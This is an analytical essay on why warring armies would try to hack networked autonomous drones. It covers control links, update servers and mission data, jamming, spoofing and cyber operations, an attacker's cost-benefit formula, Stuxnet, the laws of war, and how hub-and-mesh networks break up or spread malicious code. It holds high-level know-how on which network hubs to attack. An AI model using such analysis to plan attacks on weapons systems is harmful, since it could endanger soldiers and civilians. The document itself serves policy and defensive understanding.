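# Why enemies at war would try to hack networked autonomous weapons, and what that means for building and using them

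## How autonomous weapons depend on networks

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Most of those in the news are small aircraft carrying explosives, but a missile battery or a boat can also qualify, since the definition depends on what the weapon does. The person who activates it may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out.

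Much of what newspapers call a drone falls outside this definition. If a pilot watches a video feed and decides on the strike, the aircraft is remotely controlled, even if its electronics are advanced. The definition does cover some fairly simple machines, such as the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over a wide area until it detects a radar and then dives at it. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) classes the Harpy as fully autonomous. Governments have argued about rules for such weapons for more than a decade. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reported that a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026 gave experts two more years to draft an international instrument and left open whether it would be legally binding.

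A networked weapon depends on other computers for orders, data, navigation or software updates, before or during a mission. Nearly every modern autonomous weapon is networked, including those that fly in complete radio silence, because somebody had to load the software and target descriptions first. That dependence gives an enemy something to attack besides the airframe. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper by Vignard for the UN's disarmament research institute, says that everything that runs on software is open to attack or manipulation.

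### Three forms of human control

Scharre sorts autonomous machines by how much control a person has once the machine is running. The most restricted machines wait for a person's approval before each attack. Supervised machines continue on their own unless someone stops them. Fully autonomous machines operate where nobody can monitor them and intervene in time.

With Ukraine's Hornet strike drone, for example, the operator approves a target by marking it on the video feed, and the drone's software then tracks it. If Russian jamming cuts the connection in the last seconds, or a steep dive breaks the antenna's contact with the satellites, the drone flies on to the marked target by itself, according to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. Because a person chose the target, a Hornet flown this way is not an autonomous weapon, even though a computer steers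 the final stretch. But the operator cannot reverse the decision after the connection is lost.

The American Patriot air-defence system has an automatic mode in which a battery can launch without a separate order for each shot, while its human supervisors can shut it down. Scharre recounts that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, interference produced a false missile track on one battery's screens. The crew brought the system to readiness without realising that, in automatic mode, this amounted to an order to fire, and the missile hit an American F-18. Supervision did not prevent that strike, but it let people halt the battery before it fired at anything else, which is most of what supervision can achieve.

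The third case is a Russian Molniya drone that exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing three people (The Insider, *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, 2026). Its operators had sent it towards a general area, and its software picked the point to hit. Investigators found no communication antennas in the wreckage, so nobody could have called it back.

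These categories describe how people are using a weapon at a given moment, and one model can move between them. Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade say that their Bumblebee drones work with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026). The category often depends on the control link, the connection through which people supervise, redirect or recall a weapon. Scharre measures the danger of a malfunction by the damage the weapon could do before a person can correct it. If the control link fails or an enemy cuts it, and the weapon goes on choosing targets, a supervised weapon becomes one that nobody can stop until it hits something, runs out of ammunition or comes home.

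### From factory to target

An attack drone depends first on the suppliers of its parts. Ukrainian intelligence officers who took apart a Russian V2U, a drone that picks its own targets, found an Nvidia computer module, an Intel wireless adapter, a Sony light sensor, a Swiss microcontroller and many Chinese parts, according to International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. Ukraine builds a growing share of its own drones but still buys chips and electronics abroad, an interviewee told GZERO Media in 2025. Such components often come with their own software. The US Congress's audit office, GAO, warned in 2018 that many American weapons rely on commercial and open-source software and inherit any flaws in it.

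The drone also needs software, which it gets from an update server, a computer that supplies the whole fleet. The server sends each drone trained models as well. These are files that developers produce by showing a learning program thousands of images until it can recognise categories such as "military truck", "person" or "fuel tank". The server remains important after the drones are delivered. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2019) describes how the US military keeps changing its weapons' software while they are in service, and gives the example of new security software for the B-52, a bomber that first flew in 1952.

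Before a flight, a mission-planning computer loads the route, the area to search and the kinds of target to look for. Some Ukrainian drones navigate by comparing camera images with maps stored on board. They recognise targets by a similar comparison with examples uploaded earlier, as the military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*. A drone that relies less on signals during flight therefore relies more on the data people load into it beforehand.

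Technicians also plug in maintenance equipment, such as laptops and test sets, to look for faults and install fixes. Lawfare's *Summary* of GAO's 2018 report describes an imaginary aircraft that the auditors used as an illustration: it has twelve kinds of vulnerable software system, with maintenance on the list beside collision avoidance and targeting. Keeping a weapon off the internet does not remove this route. GAO noted that an attacker could still reach such "air gapped" systems through USB devices and compact discs, in a passage quoted by Journal of Cyber Policy's *Checking In On the GAO Report. Yeah, That One…*

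In the air, the drone may receive commands from a control station, the computer its operators use. The control link between them can run over radio, through a satellite or along a fibre-optic cable that the drone unreels behind it. The Hornet uses SpaceX's Starlink satellite service, so the link between operator and weapon runs through a private company's equipment. The drone uses navigation signals, usually from GPS satellites, to work out its position.

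Finally, drones can send one another positions and targets. These links are still few, but planners expect them to grow. Cyprus Mail's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts new paradigm of warfare* (2026) reports that Danylo Tsvok, head of the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, predicted that a single network of AI systems would soon oversee the battlefield and lead to a "war of operating systems" with Russia within three to five years.

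A drone without antennas, like the one at Zaporizhzhia, flies without using a control station, a communications link or other drones. It is still a networked weapon because it depended on a network before take-off, when its makers bought the Nvidia module from a supplier, trained the model on a computer and copied the files to the drone.

### Four kinds of interference

Jamming means drowning a radio signal in noise so that the receiver cannot use it. Russian forces constantly jam GPS, video feeds and control links. Jamming requires a strong enough transmitter within range, but no knowledge of the drone's software. The receiver can use the signal again once the transmitter is switched off.

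Spoofing means sending a false signal or false data that the receiver takes for genuine. A drone that accepts a counterfeit satellite signal may get its position wrong by several kilometres, even though its calculations are correct. Spoofing is harder than jamming because the receiver must accept the imitation as genuine.

In a cyber operation, an attacker gains access to an enemy's computers or software to spy, disrupt, corrupt or take control. GAO describes the usual steps. The attacker learns as much as possible about the system and looks for a vulnerability, a flaw in software, hardware or procedure that an attacker can use. They then need an exploit, a method or program that uses that flaw. If the exploit works, the attacker gets into the system, and may expand their access step by step and then wait for a good moment to act. Attackers can also learn about a system from wreckage. The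 specialists who examined the Zaporizhzhia drone worked out how it recognised objects by reading its unencrypted onboard code, according to Yeniçağ's *Savaş alanında korkutan milat*.

An enemy can also exploit a weapon's predictable behaviour without breaking into its computers, which Scharre calls "behavioral hacking". Yeniçağ reports that people in Zaporizhzhia now hang plastic sheets at odd angles around the gas cylinders at petrol stations, in the hope that the drones' cameras will not recognise the cylinders. Scharre gives a civilian example from the stock market. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulation that may have contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly a tenth of its value in minutes. A trader who can predict how rival trading programs will react to certain orders can trick them without breaking into them.

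Jamming, spoofing and cyber operations can overlap. Sending a drone a forged order that it simply obeys is spoofing, but if the message also exploits a flaw and leaves the sender with access to the flight computer, it is a cyber operation delivered by radio. An intruder who alters the maps in a planning computer feeds the drone false data, as a spoofer does, but has broken in to do it. An enemy who knows that a drone flies home when it loses contact can jam it to make it do so. The workable test is whether the attacker has got into a computer or its software. If so, the act is a cyber operation, whatever else it involves, and the access may outlast the attack.

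### How far such weapons are in use

Most military drones are still flown by remote control. Along the front in Ukraine, remotely piloted drones patrol a "kill zone" some 20 miles deep, and Russia alone builds more than six million drones a year, according to The Week's *A killer robot revolution*. Some recent changes have improved remote control. For example, some drones are now steered through a cable, which leaves no radio signal to jam. These make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026).

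Drones that can fly the last stretch to a target autonomously are spreading quickly. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat experience for a Ukrainian drone regiment, says that many Ukrainian drones can stay on a marked target after losing contact. He adds that people are still substantially involved in operating the systems now deployed, above all in choosing the target. *Lethal algorithms*, by the weapons expert Amy McAuliffe, describes an add-on package that takes over for the final 500 metres. Many newer systems shift towards autonomous operation when the enemy jams them, according to NDTV's *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*.

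Fully autonomous drones exist, but nobody outside the Russian and Ukrainian armies can say how common they are. McAuliffe estimates that AI-guided drones of all kinds make up a small percentage of the millions deployed, but says there are no reliable numbers. Russia fielded the V2U in early 2025, and examples from late that year had no external communications hardware. Ukraine says it has used a drone in Crimea that selects its own targets, though not one in mass production. This seems to conflict with Zhluktenko's account, unless he was leaving out experimental models.

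Even "a small percentage" could be a large number of drones, since one percent of Russia's yearly output would be more than 60,000 aircraft. In July 2026 a Ukrainian specialist known as "Flash" said that Russia had begun using an autonomous Molniya drone on a mass scale at Zaporizhzhia (Костенко, 2026, *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*). McAuliffe calls the petrol-station attack partial autonomy because people chose the area, while others call it full autonomy because software chose the target. The drone was an autonomous weapon under the definition given at the start, since people choose the area for every such weapon.

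### An example fleet

An invented fleet makes the arithmetic easier to follow, because real fleets are secret, mixed and constantly changing. It has 1,000 attack drones, all running identical software. Twenty control stations serve 50 drones each, and one update server sends software and trained models to all the drones.

Two features of this fleet matter to an attacker. First, it has hubs, points on which many others depend. A control station is a hub for 50 drones, or 5% of the fleet, and the update server is a hub for all 1,000. Second, the drones run identical software, so they have shared vulnerabilities, and a software flaw in one is present in all of them. Vignard adds that such a flaw may go unnoticed for longer in an autonomous weapon than in an ordinary one, because its operators are further from it in space and time and interact with it less. Scharre therefore advises armies to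 add up the damage that all weapons of one type could do if they failed together. For the example fleet, that means planning for 1,000 drones to fail at once, even if testers have seen only one go wrong.

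## What an attacker gains by breaking in

Scharre, who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, expects enemies to have strong incentives to hack these weapons in particular, because a successful intruder might turn them on the troops who launched them. He points out that enemies are a military system's "very reason for being", and they will look for any way to make it fail. Engineers who build airliners or nuclear power stations have to think about faults, bad weather and human error, but unlike weapons designers, they can assume that everyone involved wants the machine to work.

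Vignard adds that autonomous weapons drive investment in cyber operations. An army facing such weapons needs a way to stop them, and a cyber operation is attractive because an intruder can plant an exploit in advance and trigger it without warning. The owner then improves the software's security and the enemy looks for better exploits, in an arms race. Kwik, in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, also expects countermeasures against military AI to spread as armies use more of it.

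When Vignard was writing in 2017, this was mostly a forecast. Wilson and Donnelly (2026) report that cyber operations are already increasingly aimed at hijacking, misdirecting or disabling autonomous drones before they reach their targets. Attackers also have more to gain from hacking a larger fleet. Few armies would spend months studying a drone that exists as three prototypes, but if the enemy has 1,000 of them and relies on them, the same work could give an attacker a way into all 1,000.

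### Five gains

A successful intruder can collect intelligence, disable weapons, misdirect them, turn them on their owners, or destroy the owners' trust in them.

Intelligence usually comes first because the other gains depend on it. A well-documented example is Stuxnet, a malicious program that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012), citing anonymous officials, reports that the operation began with a small program called a beacon, which mapped how the plant's computers controlled its centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that purify uranium. The beacon was not meant to break anything, and it took months to send its map back to the US National Security Agency.

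An intruder in the example fleet's planning computers could read the drones' routes, search areas and target descriptions. The intruder's army could then place guns under the routes and move its trucks out of the search areas. As long as nothing breaks, the owner has little reason to look for an intruder, so the spying can go on for a long time. Using the same access for sabotage may reveal the intrusion and end the spying, so the attacker has to weigh one against the other.

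Disabling weapons is the simplest form of sabotage. An intruder might stop the drones from starting, crash their flight computers or shut down the control stations. Until technicians restore the software, the drones are as useless to their owner as if they had been shot down. The attacker can also choose when to disable them, such as the hour before an offensive. Cyberattacks can also work very quickly. Scharre told the podcast 80,000 Hours that some Russian cyberattacks had taken down Ukrainian digital infrastructure within seconds.

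A misdirected drone flies to the wrong place or attacks the wrong thing, so the owner wastes a weapon and may not know why. Scharre recounts that in 2015 two hackers showed they could take control of the steering, brakes and transmission of certain cars while they were on the road. An intruder may not need live control of a drone, because a false position in its mission plan would also misdirect it. Small errors can be more useful to the attacker than large ones. The owner will investigate the same day if fifty drones dive into the sea, but may blame the wind, cheap parts or jamming if they miss by 30 metres.

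Turning weapons on their owners would do the most direct damage. Kallenborn's *Swords and Shields* treats it as the extreme case of manipulation. It is also the hardest of the five, since the intruder has to make the weapon treat its owner's troops as targets, and some of those troops have to be within reach. A small drone already deep in enemy territory may not have enough power left to fly back to them.

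Accidents give some idea of what such an attack could do. Before a Patriot battery shot down an American F-18 in 2003, another had destroyed a British Tornado in the same war after mistaking it for a missile that homes in on radars. According to Scharre, the Patriots fired at eleven targets during the campaign, so these two aircraft made up 18% of them. An intruder would try to cause the same kind of mistake deliberately and repeatedly, in every weapon with the same flaw. Scharre calls this risk "mass fratricide".

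An intrusion can lead the owner to stop trusting, and stop using, more weapons than the attacker reached. Vignard imagines an autonomous weapon that attacks its own side after an enemy has tampered with it. The owner would not know at first whether a malfunction, a human error or an attack was to blame, and might ground every weapon of that type until investigators found the cause. If the owner of the example fleet loses the 50 drones that depend on one control station and grounds the other 950 as a precaution, the attacker has put all 1,000 out of action, twenty times as many as the operation reached.

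Something similar reportedly happened at Natanz. Stuxnet made centrifuges speed up or slow down until they broke, while sending the control room signals that showed normal operation. When a few machines failed, Sanger writes, the Iranians shut down whole "stands" of 164 linked centrifuges and searched all of them for sabotage. If three machines in a stand had broken, the shutdown would have idled 161 healthy ones. The plant's managers fired people. According to talk at the UN's nuclear watchdog, they also came to distrust their instruments so much that they sent staff to sit in the plant and report by radio what they saw.

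The attackers seem to have preferred this confusion to more dramatic damage. Dark Reading's *Stuxnet's Earlier Version Much More Powerful And Dangerous, New Analysis Finds* quotes the security analyst Ralph Langner, who argues that an early version of the program could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once. But Iranian engineers would easily have found the cause. He thinks the attackers instead aimed to strain the rotors so that they would break early, though not necessarily during an attack.

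How much Stuxnet achieved is less certain. The Obama administration's internal estimates put the delay to Iran's programme at 18 months to two years, while sceptics told Sanger that enrichment had steadily recovered. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* concluded that Stuxnet failed if it was meant to destroy every centrifuge, but may have succeeded for a while if it was meant to do limited damage and stay hidden. The sources also differ on when the damage happened. Sanger's account puts the loss of nearly 1,000 centrifuges in the weeks after Stuxnet's discovery in summer 2010. The institute's analysis, which D'Ascanio (2015), in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, reprints as part of a law-school case study, says that Iran replaced about 1,000 in late 2009 or early 2010.

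Iran was not at war, so it could stop 164 machines at Natanz while engineers searched them. An army under attack may keep flying drones it only half trusts, because otherwise it would have to fight without them. It would still need to run extra checks before each launch and reassign people to watch machines that were supposed to free them for other work.

### When the gain exceeds the cost

A simple formula shows when breaking in is worth the trouble:

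**Expected gain = p × N × s × v − C**

Here *p* is the chance that the operation succeeds, *N* is the number of weapons that share the flaw, and *s* is the fraction of them that the attacker can reach before the owner repairs the flaw. *v* is the value to the attacker of stopping one weapon, and *C* is the cost of the operation, which the attacker pays whether or not it succeeds.

Suppose, for illustration, that the operation against the example fleet has a 20% chance of success, all 1,000 drones share the flaw, and the attacker can reach half of them before the owner fixes it. On average, the operation disables 0.2 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 100 drones. If each drone would otherwise have done $50,000 of damage, the operation prevents an average of $5 million of damage. If it costs $2 million, the attacker's expected gain is $3 million.

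Suppose the same army shoots the drones down one by one. Each interceptor costs $10,000 and hits half the time, so the army spends an average of $20,000 for every drone it brings down. Shooting down 100 drones costs $2 million and prevents $5 million of damage, which also leaves a gain of $3 million.

The two methods tie in this example, but they scale differently. If the enemy had 10,000 drones with the same flaw, the cyber operation would disable 1,000 on average and still cost about $2 million. Shooting down 1,000 drones would cost $20 million. With a fleet of only 100 drones, the cyber operation would disable ten on average and lose $1.5 million, while shooting down ten would still be worthwhile. Cyber operations therefore become more attractive as fleets become larger and more uniform, because copies of the same software share its flaws. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that developing software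 may be expensive but copying it costs almost nothing, which encourages armies to field autonomous weapons in large numbers.

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Changed assumption | Drones disabled on average | Expected gain |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 100 | $3 million |
| Chance of success is 1% | 5 | −$1.75 million |
| Chance of success is 50% | 250 | $10.5 million |
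| Attacker reaches only one control station's drones (5%) | 10 | −$1.5 million |
| Attacker reaches every drone through the update server | 200 | $8 million |
| Only 200 drones share the flaw | 20 | −$1 million |
| Each drone is worth $100,000 to the attacker | 100 | $8 million |
| Operation costs $4 million | 100 | $1 million |

Doubling any of the first four quantities has the same effect, because the formula multiplies them together. The most important quantity is therefore the one the attacker knows least about, which is usually the chance of success. An attacker can estimate the size of an enemy fleet from wreckage and production figures, and can see how much damage a typical drone does. But the chance of breaking in might be 1% or 50%, and in this example the operation breaks even at 8%. The next most important quantity is the share of drones within reach, which depends largely on whether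 the intruder gets into a hub.

It's also unclear how AI will change an attacker's chance of success. Scharre compares defending software to guarding a castle whose walls run for miles, when an attacker needs only one unlocked door. AI tools that find flaws in software could help attackers get in sooner. But defenders can run the same tools on their own software before they deploy it, and programs written by AI may eventually contain fewer flaws. Scharre said he had heard good analysts argue for both sides.

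The averages also don't show that cyber operations are much less reliable than shooting drones down. In the original example, the cyber operation costs $2 million and fails four times out of five. When it works, it stops 500 drones. A commander who expects a raid tonight can't rely on those odds and will still want guns and interceptors. An army with enough money will use cyber operations to reduce the number of drones and shoot at those that still arrive.

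The formula leaves out the value of intelligence, which may be worth having even if the attacker never disables a drone. It also leaves out the owner's loss of trust in the drones. If the operation reaches 500 drones and the owner grounds the other 500, the attacker does as well as if it had reached all 1,000, and the expected gain rises from $3 million to $8 million for as long as the grounding lasts.

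### How autonomy raises the stakes

Crewed aircraft and remotely piloted drones also run on flawed software, so one could object that none of this is special to autonomous weapons. Olejnik's *The Risk of Cyberattacks on Weapons Systems* cites a declassified 2021 briefing in which the US Department of Defense disclosed cybersecurity risks in a missile warning system, a tactical radio, a guided missile and the B-2 bomber, which can carry nuclear weapons. Olejnik thinks virtually every country's weapons have similar problems.

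The reply is right about the vulnerabilities, but it leaves out what happens after the attacker gets in. A crew can refuse an absurd order. Soldiers told by radio to attack their own side will probably take it for a clumsy enemy trick, and if the target coordinates turn out to be their own base, they will assume someone has made a mistake. Scharre argues that autonomous weapons lack this protection because they cannot consider the wider situation. The Patriot that hit the Tornado could not detect afterwards that it had destroyed a friendly aircraft.

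Scharre's best-known example of human judgement is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at a missile-warning centre in September 1983. The computers reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Petrov thought a real attack would involve far more than five, and he knew the satellite system was new. He correctly reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches. Scharre says an automated system in Petrov's place would have done whatever it was programmed to do.

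Human crews are an imperfect safeguard, though. An internal US Army investigation criticised Patriot crews for trusting their system without question, and a person authorised the shot at the Tornado. An intruder who puts a convincing false picture on a crew's screens may get them to fire. But an attacker who wants to fool fifty crews has to convince each one, and any of them may notice that something is wrong.

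A hack of an autonomous weapon may also take longer to detect. The pilot of a remotely piloted drone can see on the video feed that the aircraft is turning the wrong way. Vignard asks how operators would know that a drone out of contact was still working properly. Even on ordinary computers, flaws can stay hidden for a long time. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used security software, went undiscovered for nearly two and a half years. Vignard also cites an estimate that such flaws last ten months on average before anyone finds and fixes them.

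Learning systems make detection harder still, because they sometimes do surprising things even when they are working well. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a good move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts called "non-human". Vignard worries that operators who get used to strange but successful behaviour will lose one possible sign that a weapon is under enemy influence.

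The longer a weapon can act before anyone corrects it, the more an intruder can do with it. Scharre compares two weapons that attack radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, and its operator has to fire it at a known or likely target. The Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If a fault made both weapons mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, the Harpy would be more dangerous because it has more time and space to find the wrong target. A reusable drone with several missiles would be even more dangerous, because it could keep firing until it ran out of missiles.

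An attacker gains more when weapons behave identically. Drones with the same software and the same inputs are likely to make the same mistake, whereas two pilots who receive the same false order may react differently, and one may call the other to ask about it. Vignard notes that shared code also helps weapons work together, so an army has to weigh that benefit against the risk.

The case for a difference between autonomous and other weapons is weakest for remotely piloted drones. A pilot who has lost control of a hijacked drone can only watch, and nobody is aboard to refuse the intruder's orders. Still, the pilot may notice the hijacking sooner than anyone would with an autonomous weapon, and stop the next launch. Some autonomous weapons are harder to attack during flight than piloted ones, because a drone without antennas cannot receive an intruder's signals. But the lack of antennas doesn't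 help if the intruder got into the software before take-off, and it prevents the owner from calling the drone back. By closing some routes of attack, autonomy can make a successful intrusion less likely, but it can also make the consequences worse.

### Fewer restraints in war

In peacetime, a government that interferes with another country's weapons takes a serious political risk. Olejnik warns that the victim could treat this as interference in its internal affairs and retaliate, which might even lead to armed conflict. Such worries affected the Stuxnet operation. According to Sanger, President Obama repeatedly expressed concern that if the United States admitted to using cyberweapons, other countries, terrorists or hackers could use the admission to justify their own attacks.

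War removes much of this restraint. The two sides are already bombing each other, so the threat of retaliation for hacking a drone adds little deterrence. Some restraint remains, especially towards countries that are not yet fighting. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that Russia had carefully calibrated its escalation against NATO even while fighting Ukraine with nearly everything it had. An army might therefore hack the enemy's drones freely but hesitate to attack a satellite company that carries their control link but is based in a neutral country.

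The law also changes in an armed conflict, when each side may attack the other's military objectives, of which weapons are the clearest example. Maxime Nijs, a legal researcher at Ghent University, explains in *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* (Articles of War, 2026) that hacking or jamming an enemy's weapons is in principle a lawful defensive operation. He writes that attack drones are military objectives by nature.

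The attacker must still consider civilians. Nijs argues that if jamming or hacking is likely to make armed drones crash into a city, the operation legally counts as an attack. The expected harm to civilians must then not be excessive compared with the military advantage. The attacker must also consider alternatives, such as shooting the drones down, if these are feasible and would harm fewer people.

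Redirecting a captured weapon at civilians is illegal. *Scenario 27*, a legal exercise from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia, describes a state that hacks an incoming missile and sends it back into a residential district of the country that fired it. The analysis treats the redirection as a new attack for which the hackers' state is responsible, and finds that the state broke the law even though it was trying to protect its own people. Sending the missile back at the battery that launched it could be lawful because the battery is a military objective, but the rules on civilian harm would still apply.

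Governments disagree about whether a cyber operation that stops something from working without physically damaging it is an "attack". CCDCOE lists Denmark, Israel and Peru among those that require physical damage, and France, Germany and Japan among those that also count a loss of function. An operation that leaves 500 drones intact but useless in their hangars could therefore be an attack under the second view but not the first. This makes little difference for the drones, which are lawful targets either way. It matters more if the operation also disables civilian computers, because the strictest rules protecting civilians apply only to attacks.

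The owner of the weapons may also have a legal duty to secure them. The law requires armies to take feasible precautions to protect civilians when they attack. CCDCOE suggests that this could include securing a missile's control system against intruders who might redirect it, though it says no state has yet explicitly accepted such a duty. Nijs, writing in Articles of War, similarly thinks armies may have to make their weapons robust against known forms of interference, for example by adding a backup to GPS navigation.

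## Which parts of the network would be attacked first

An attacker who breaks into the example fleet's network could affect anything from one drone to all 1,000, depending on where they get in. But the owner is likely to guard the most important computers best, so an attacker has to weigh a target's value against the chance of getting into it.

### Single weapons and hubs

Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, thinks scholars debating cyberattacks on nuclear forces have paid too little attention to the shape of the networks. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) compares two network shapes for these forces. A network with a few large hubs and few routes between them is efficient and easy to control, but an isolated attack can bring down much of it. One with many small nodes and several routes between them keeps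 working after losses, but it costs more and is harder to control.

During the Cold War, missile warning depended on a handful of satellites, and losing even a few would have been a disaster. Modern forces collect data from many different sensors, so an attacker gains little by blinding one. Blinding many is hard because each type of sensor requires a separate exploit and separate access. Feeding false data to one sensor may not work either, since the computers that combine the readings can spot an outlier and discard it.

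Those computers are a more valuable target. According to Schneider, an intruder could shut off the electricity or cooling at the centres that house them, but most centres have backups, so the effect would probably be brief. The radio, satellite and cable connections are hard to get into, often because the attacker must be physically close to them. She worries most about an intruder who changes the data. Staff who discover that some of it is false may stop believing the rest, as the managers at Natanz reportedly did with their instruments.

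Of the targets on her list, a cyberattack on command posts would do the most damage but is the least likely to succeed. She sees a similar trade-off with the weapons. A flaw planted in a chip shared by many kinds of missile could disable them all, but planting it would mean infiltrating suppliers over many years. Her main concern is whether such attacks could push a government towards using nuclear weapons, but her comparison of targets is useful apart from that question.

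Her point about single weapons applies even more strongly to cheap drones, since an army with 1,000 of them will hardly notice the loss of one. Her point about resilience applies less well, because resilience depends on variety as well as numbers, and the example fleet has no variety. An attacker with a working exploit would only have to deliver it to every drone, and could do that through the update server.

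Drone hubs may also be easier to reach than nuclear ones. A control station can be a laptop and an antenna a few kilometres from the front. Governments limit nuclear command to a few people because they fear an unauthorised launch, and they accept that this makes the network fragile. An army with attack drones has less reason to accept that fragility and can add more control stations.

Autonomous drones also differ from nuclear missiles in what they do when the hub fails. A missile that receives no order stays where it is, but a drone that loses its control station may go on searching for targets. An attacker who wants to stop or redirect the drone has to interfere with its software or mission data, usually before take-off. The hubs that supply software and data therefore matter more to an attacker, relative to the hubs that supply orders, for autonomous weapons than for remotely piloted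 ones.

### When a network falls apart

Physicists have worked out how many nodes a network can lose before it breaks into isolated pieces. Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2000), in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, derived a general rule for large networks with random connections. It needs only the number of links that each node has, which they call *k*. The average of *k* is written ⟨k⟩, and the average of its square is ⟨k²⟩. Their ratio is

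**κ = ⟨k²⟩ / ⟨k⟩**

Squaring gives extra weight to well-connected nodes, so κ (the Greek letter kappa) is large when a few hubs have most of the links. The network falls apart when random failures have removed this fraction of its nodes:

**Breaking point = 1 − 1/(κ − 1)**

Tracing a message shows why. A message sent along a random link reaches a node with κ links on average, of which κ − 1 lead onwards, since the message arrived by the other. When some nodes have failed, some of those onward links lead nowhere. The message can still reach a large part of the network if at least one working link leads onwards on average, but otherwise it soon reaches a dead end.

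Suppose 50 drones form a mesh, a network in which they pass messages directly to one another, and each drone has four links. Every *k* is 4, so κ is 16/4 = 4 and the breaking point is 1 − 1/3, or two thirds. About 33 of the 50 drones would have to fail before the rest could no longer communicate as a group. If ten fail, nearly all of the other 40 can still reach one another by other routes.

Now suppose the 50 drones communicate only through their control station, as in the example fleet. This arrangement is called a star. If an attacker removes the station, which is one node out of 51, every drone loses contact with the operators and with the other drones.

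The formula does not really apply to the star, which is neither large nor random. If we use it anyway, with 50 links for the station and one for each drone, κ is 25.5 and the breaking point is 96%, which would make the star sturdier than the mesh. This is partly right, because the star copes well with random faults. A random fault has 50 chances in 51 of hitting a drone, and the other 49 drones then carry on as before. But an enemy can choose to attack the station, so an engineer who tests only for random breakdowns could approve a network that an enemy can disable with one attack.

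The Internet has the same weakness on a larger scale. Most of its nodes have few links, but a few have very many. Cohen and colleagues calculated that more than 99% of the nodes would have to fail at random before the network broke up. In a second paper, *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* (2001), they found that such a network breaks up after losing only a small fraction of its nodes if the best-connected ones are removed first.

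The attacker has to know which nodes are the hubs. *Stability and topology of scale-free networks under attack and defense strategies* reports that, in a network with a distribution of links like the Internet's, an attacker who knows all the hubs has to remove about 7% of the nodes. If the attacker has only a one-in-five chance of knowing the best-connected 1%, the figure rises to about 25%, which is still far lower than when nodes are removed at random. However, *On Intentional Attacks and Protections in Complex Communication Networks* reports that an attack becomes drastically less efficient if it misses the single biggest hub. In the example fleet, an attacker who disables all 20 control stations but doesn't know about the update server leaves the owner with a quick way to reinstall software on every drone.

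Communication gets worse well before a network breaks up, because messages have to take longer routes. Cohen and colleagues show that the number of steps between two nodes normally grows with the logarithm of the network's size, but near the breaking point it grows with the square root. For a mesh of 1,000 drones with four links each, that is very roughly the difference between five steps and thirty. Drones that need to share the position of a moving truck could receive it too late, even though a route still exists. *Network resilience* (2020), a review of this research, describes another measure of robustness that accounts for gradual damage by adding up the size of the largest connected group over the whole attack, instead of recording only the point of collapse.

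All these formulas are approximate for small networks. A mesh of 50 drones has no sharp breaking point, and much depends on which drones fail. *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns* includes simulations in which smaller networks of the Internet's type collapsed sooner than larger ones. *Parameters Affecting the Resilience of Scale-Free Networks to Random Failures* concludes that the Internet is less resilient than the original calculation suggested.

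Distance also affects how many losses a network can withstand. Drones can link up only when they are within radio range, as *Multi-hop Differential Topology based Algorithms for Resilient Network of UAV Swarm* (2024) assumes in its model of a swarm. A drone's neighbours are therefore often one another's neighbours, and many links lead back into the same small group. In the extreme case of a large square grid, where each drone links only to the four nearest, randomly losing about 41% of the drones is enough to break up the network, a standard mathematical result. The figure was 67% for the random mesh with the same number of links.

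### The same links can spread malicious code

A mesh network can protect against attacks on hubs by routing messages around damaged parts, but the same connections may also carry malicious code.

Newman (2002), in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks*, studied a similar problem with people and infections. In the physicist's model, an infected person passes the disease along each link with a certain probability, *T*, and then recovers or dies. Below a threshold, outbreaks die out after a few cases. Above it, an outbreak can reach a large share of the whole network. For large random networks the threshold is

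**T = 1/(κ − 1)**

The infection threshold follows from the same reasoning as the breaking point. On average, a newly infected drone has κ − 1 other neighbours, and the outbreak keeps growing if it infects more than one of them. In the mesh with four links per drone, each newly infected drone can infect three others, so the threshold is a one-in-three chance of infecting each neighbour.

The two thresholds always add up to 100%, so each extra link that helps a mesh survive losses also lets malicious code spread at a lower chance of transmission. The table shows this for large random meshes.

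| Links per drone | Random losses that break up the mesh | Chance of infection per link above which code spreads widely |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 67% | 33% |
| 6 | 80% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 11% |

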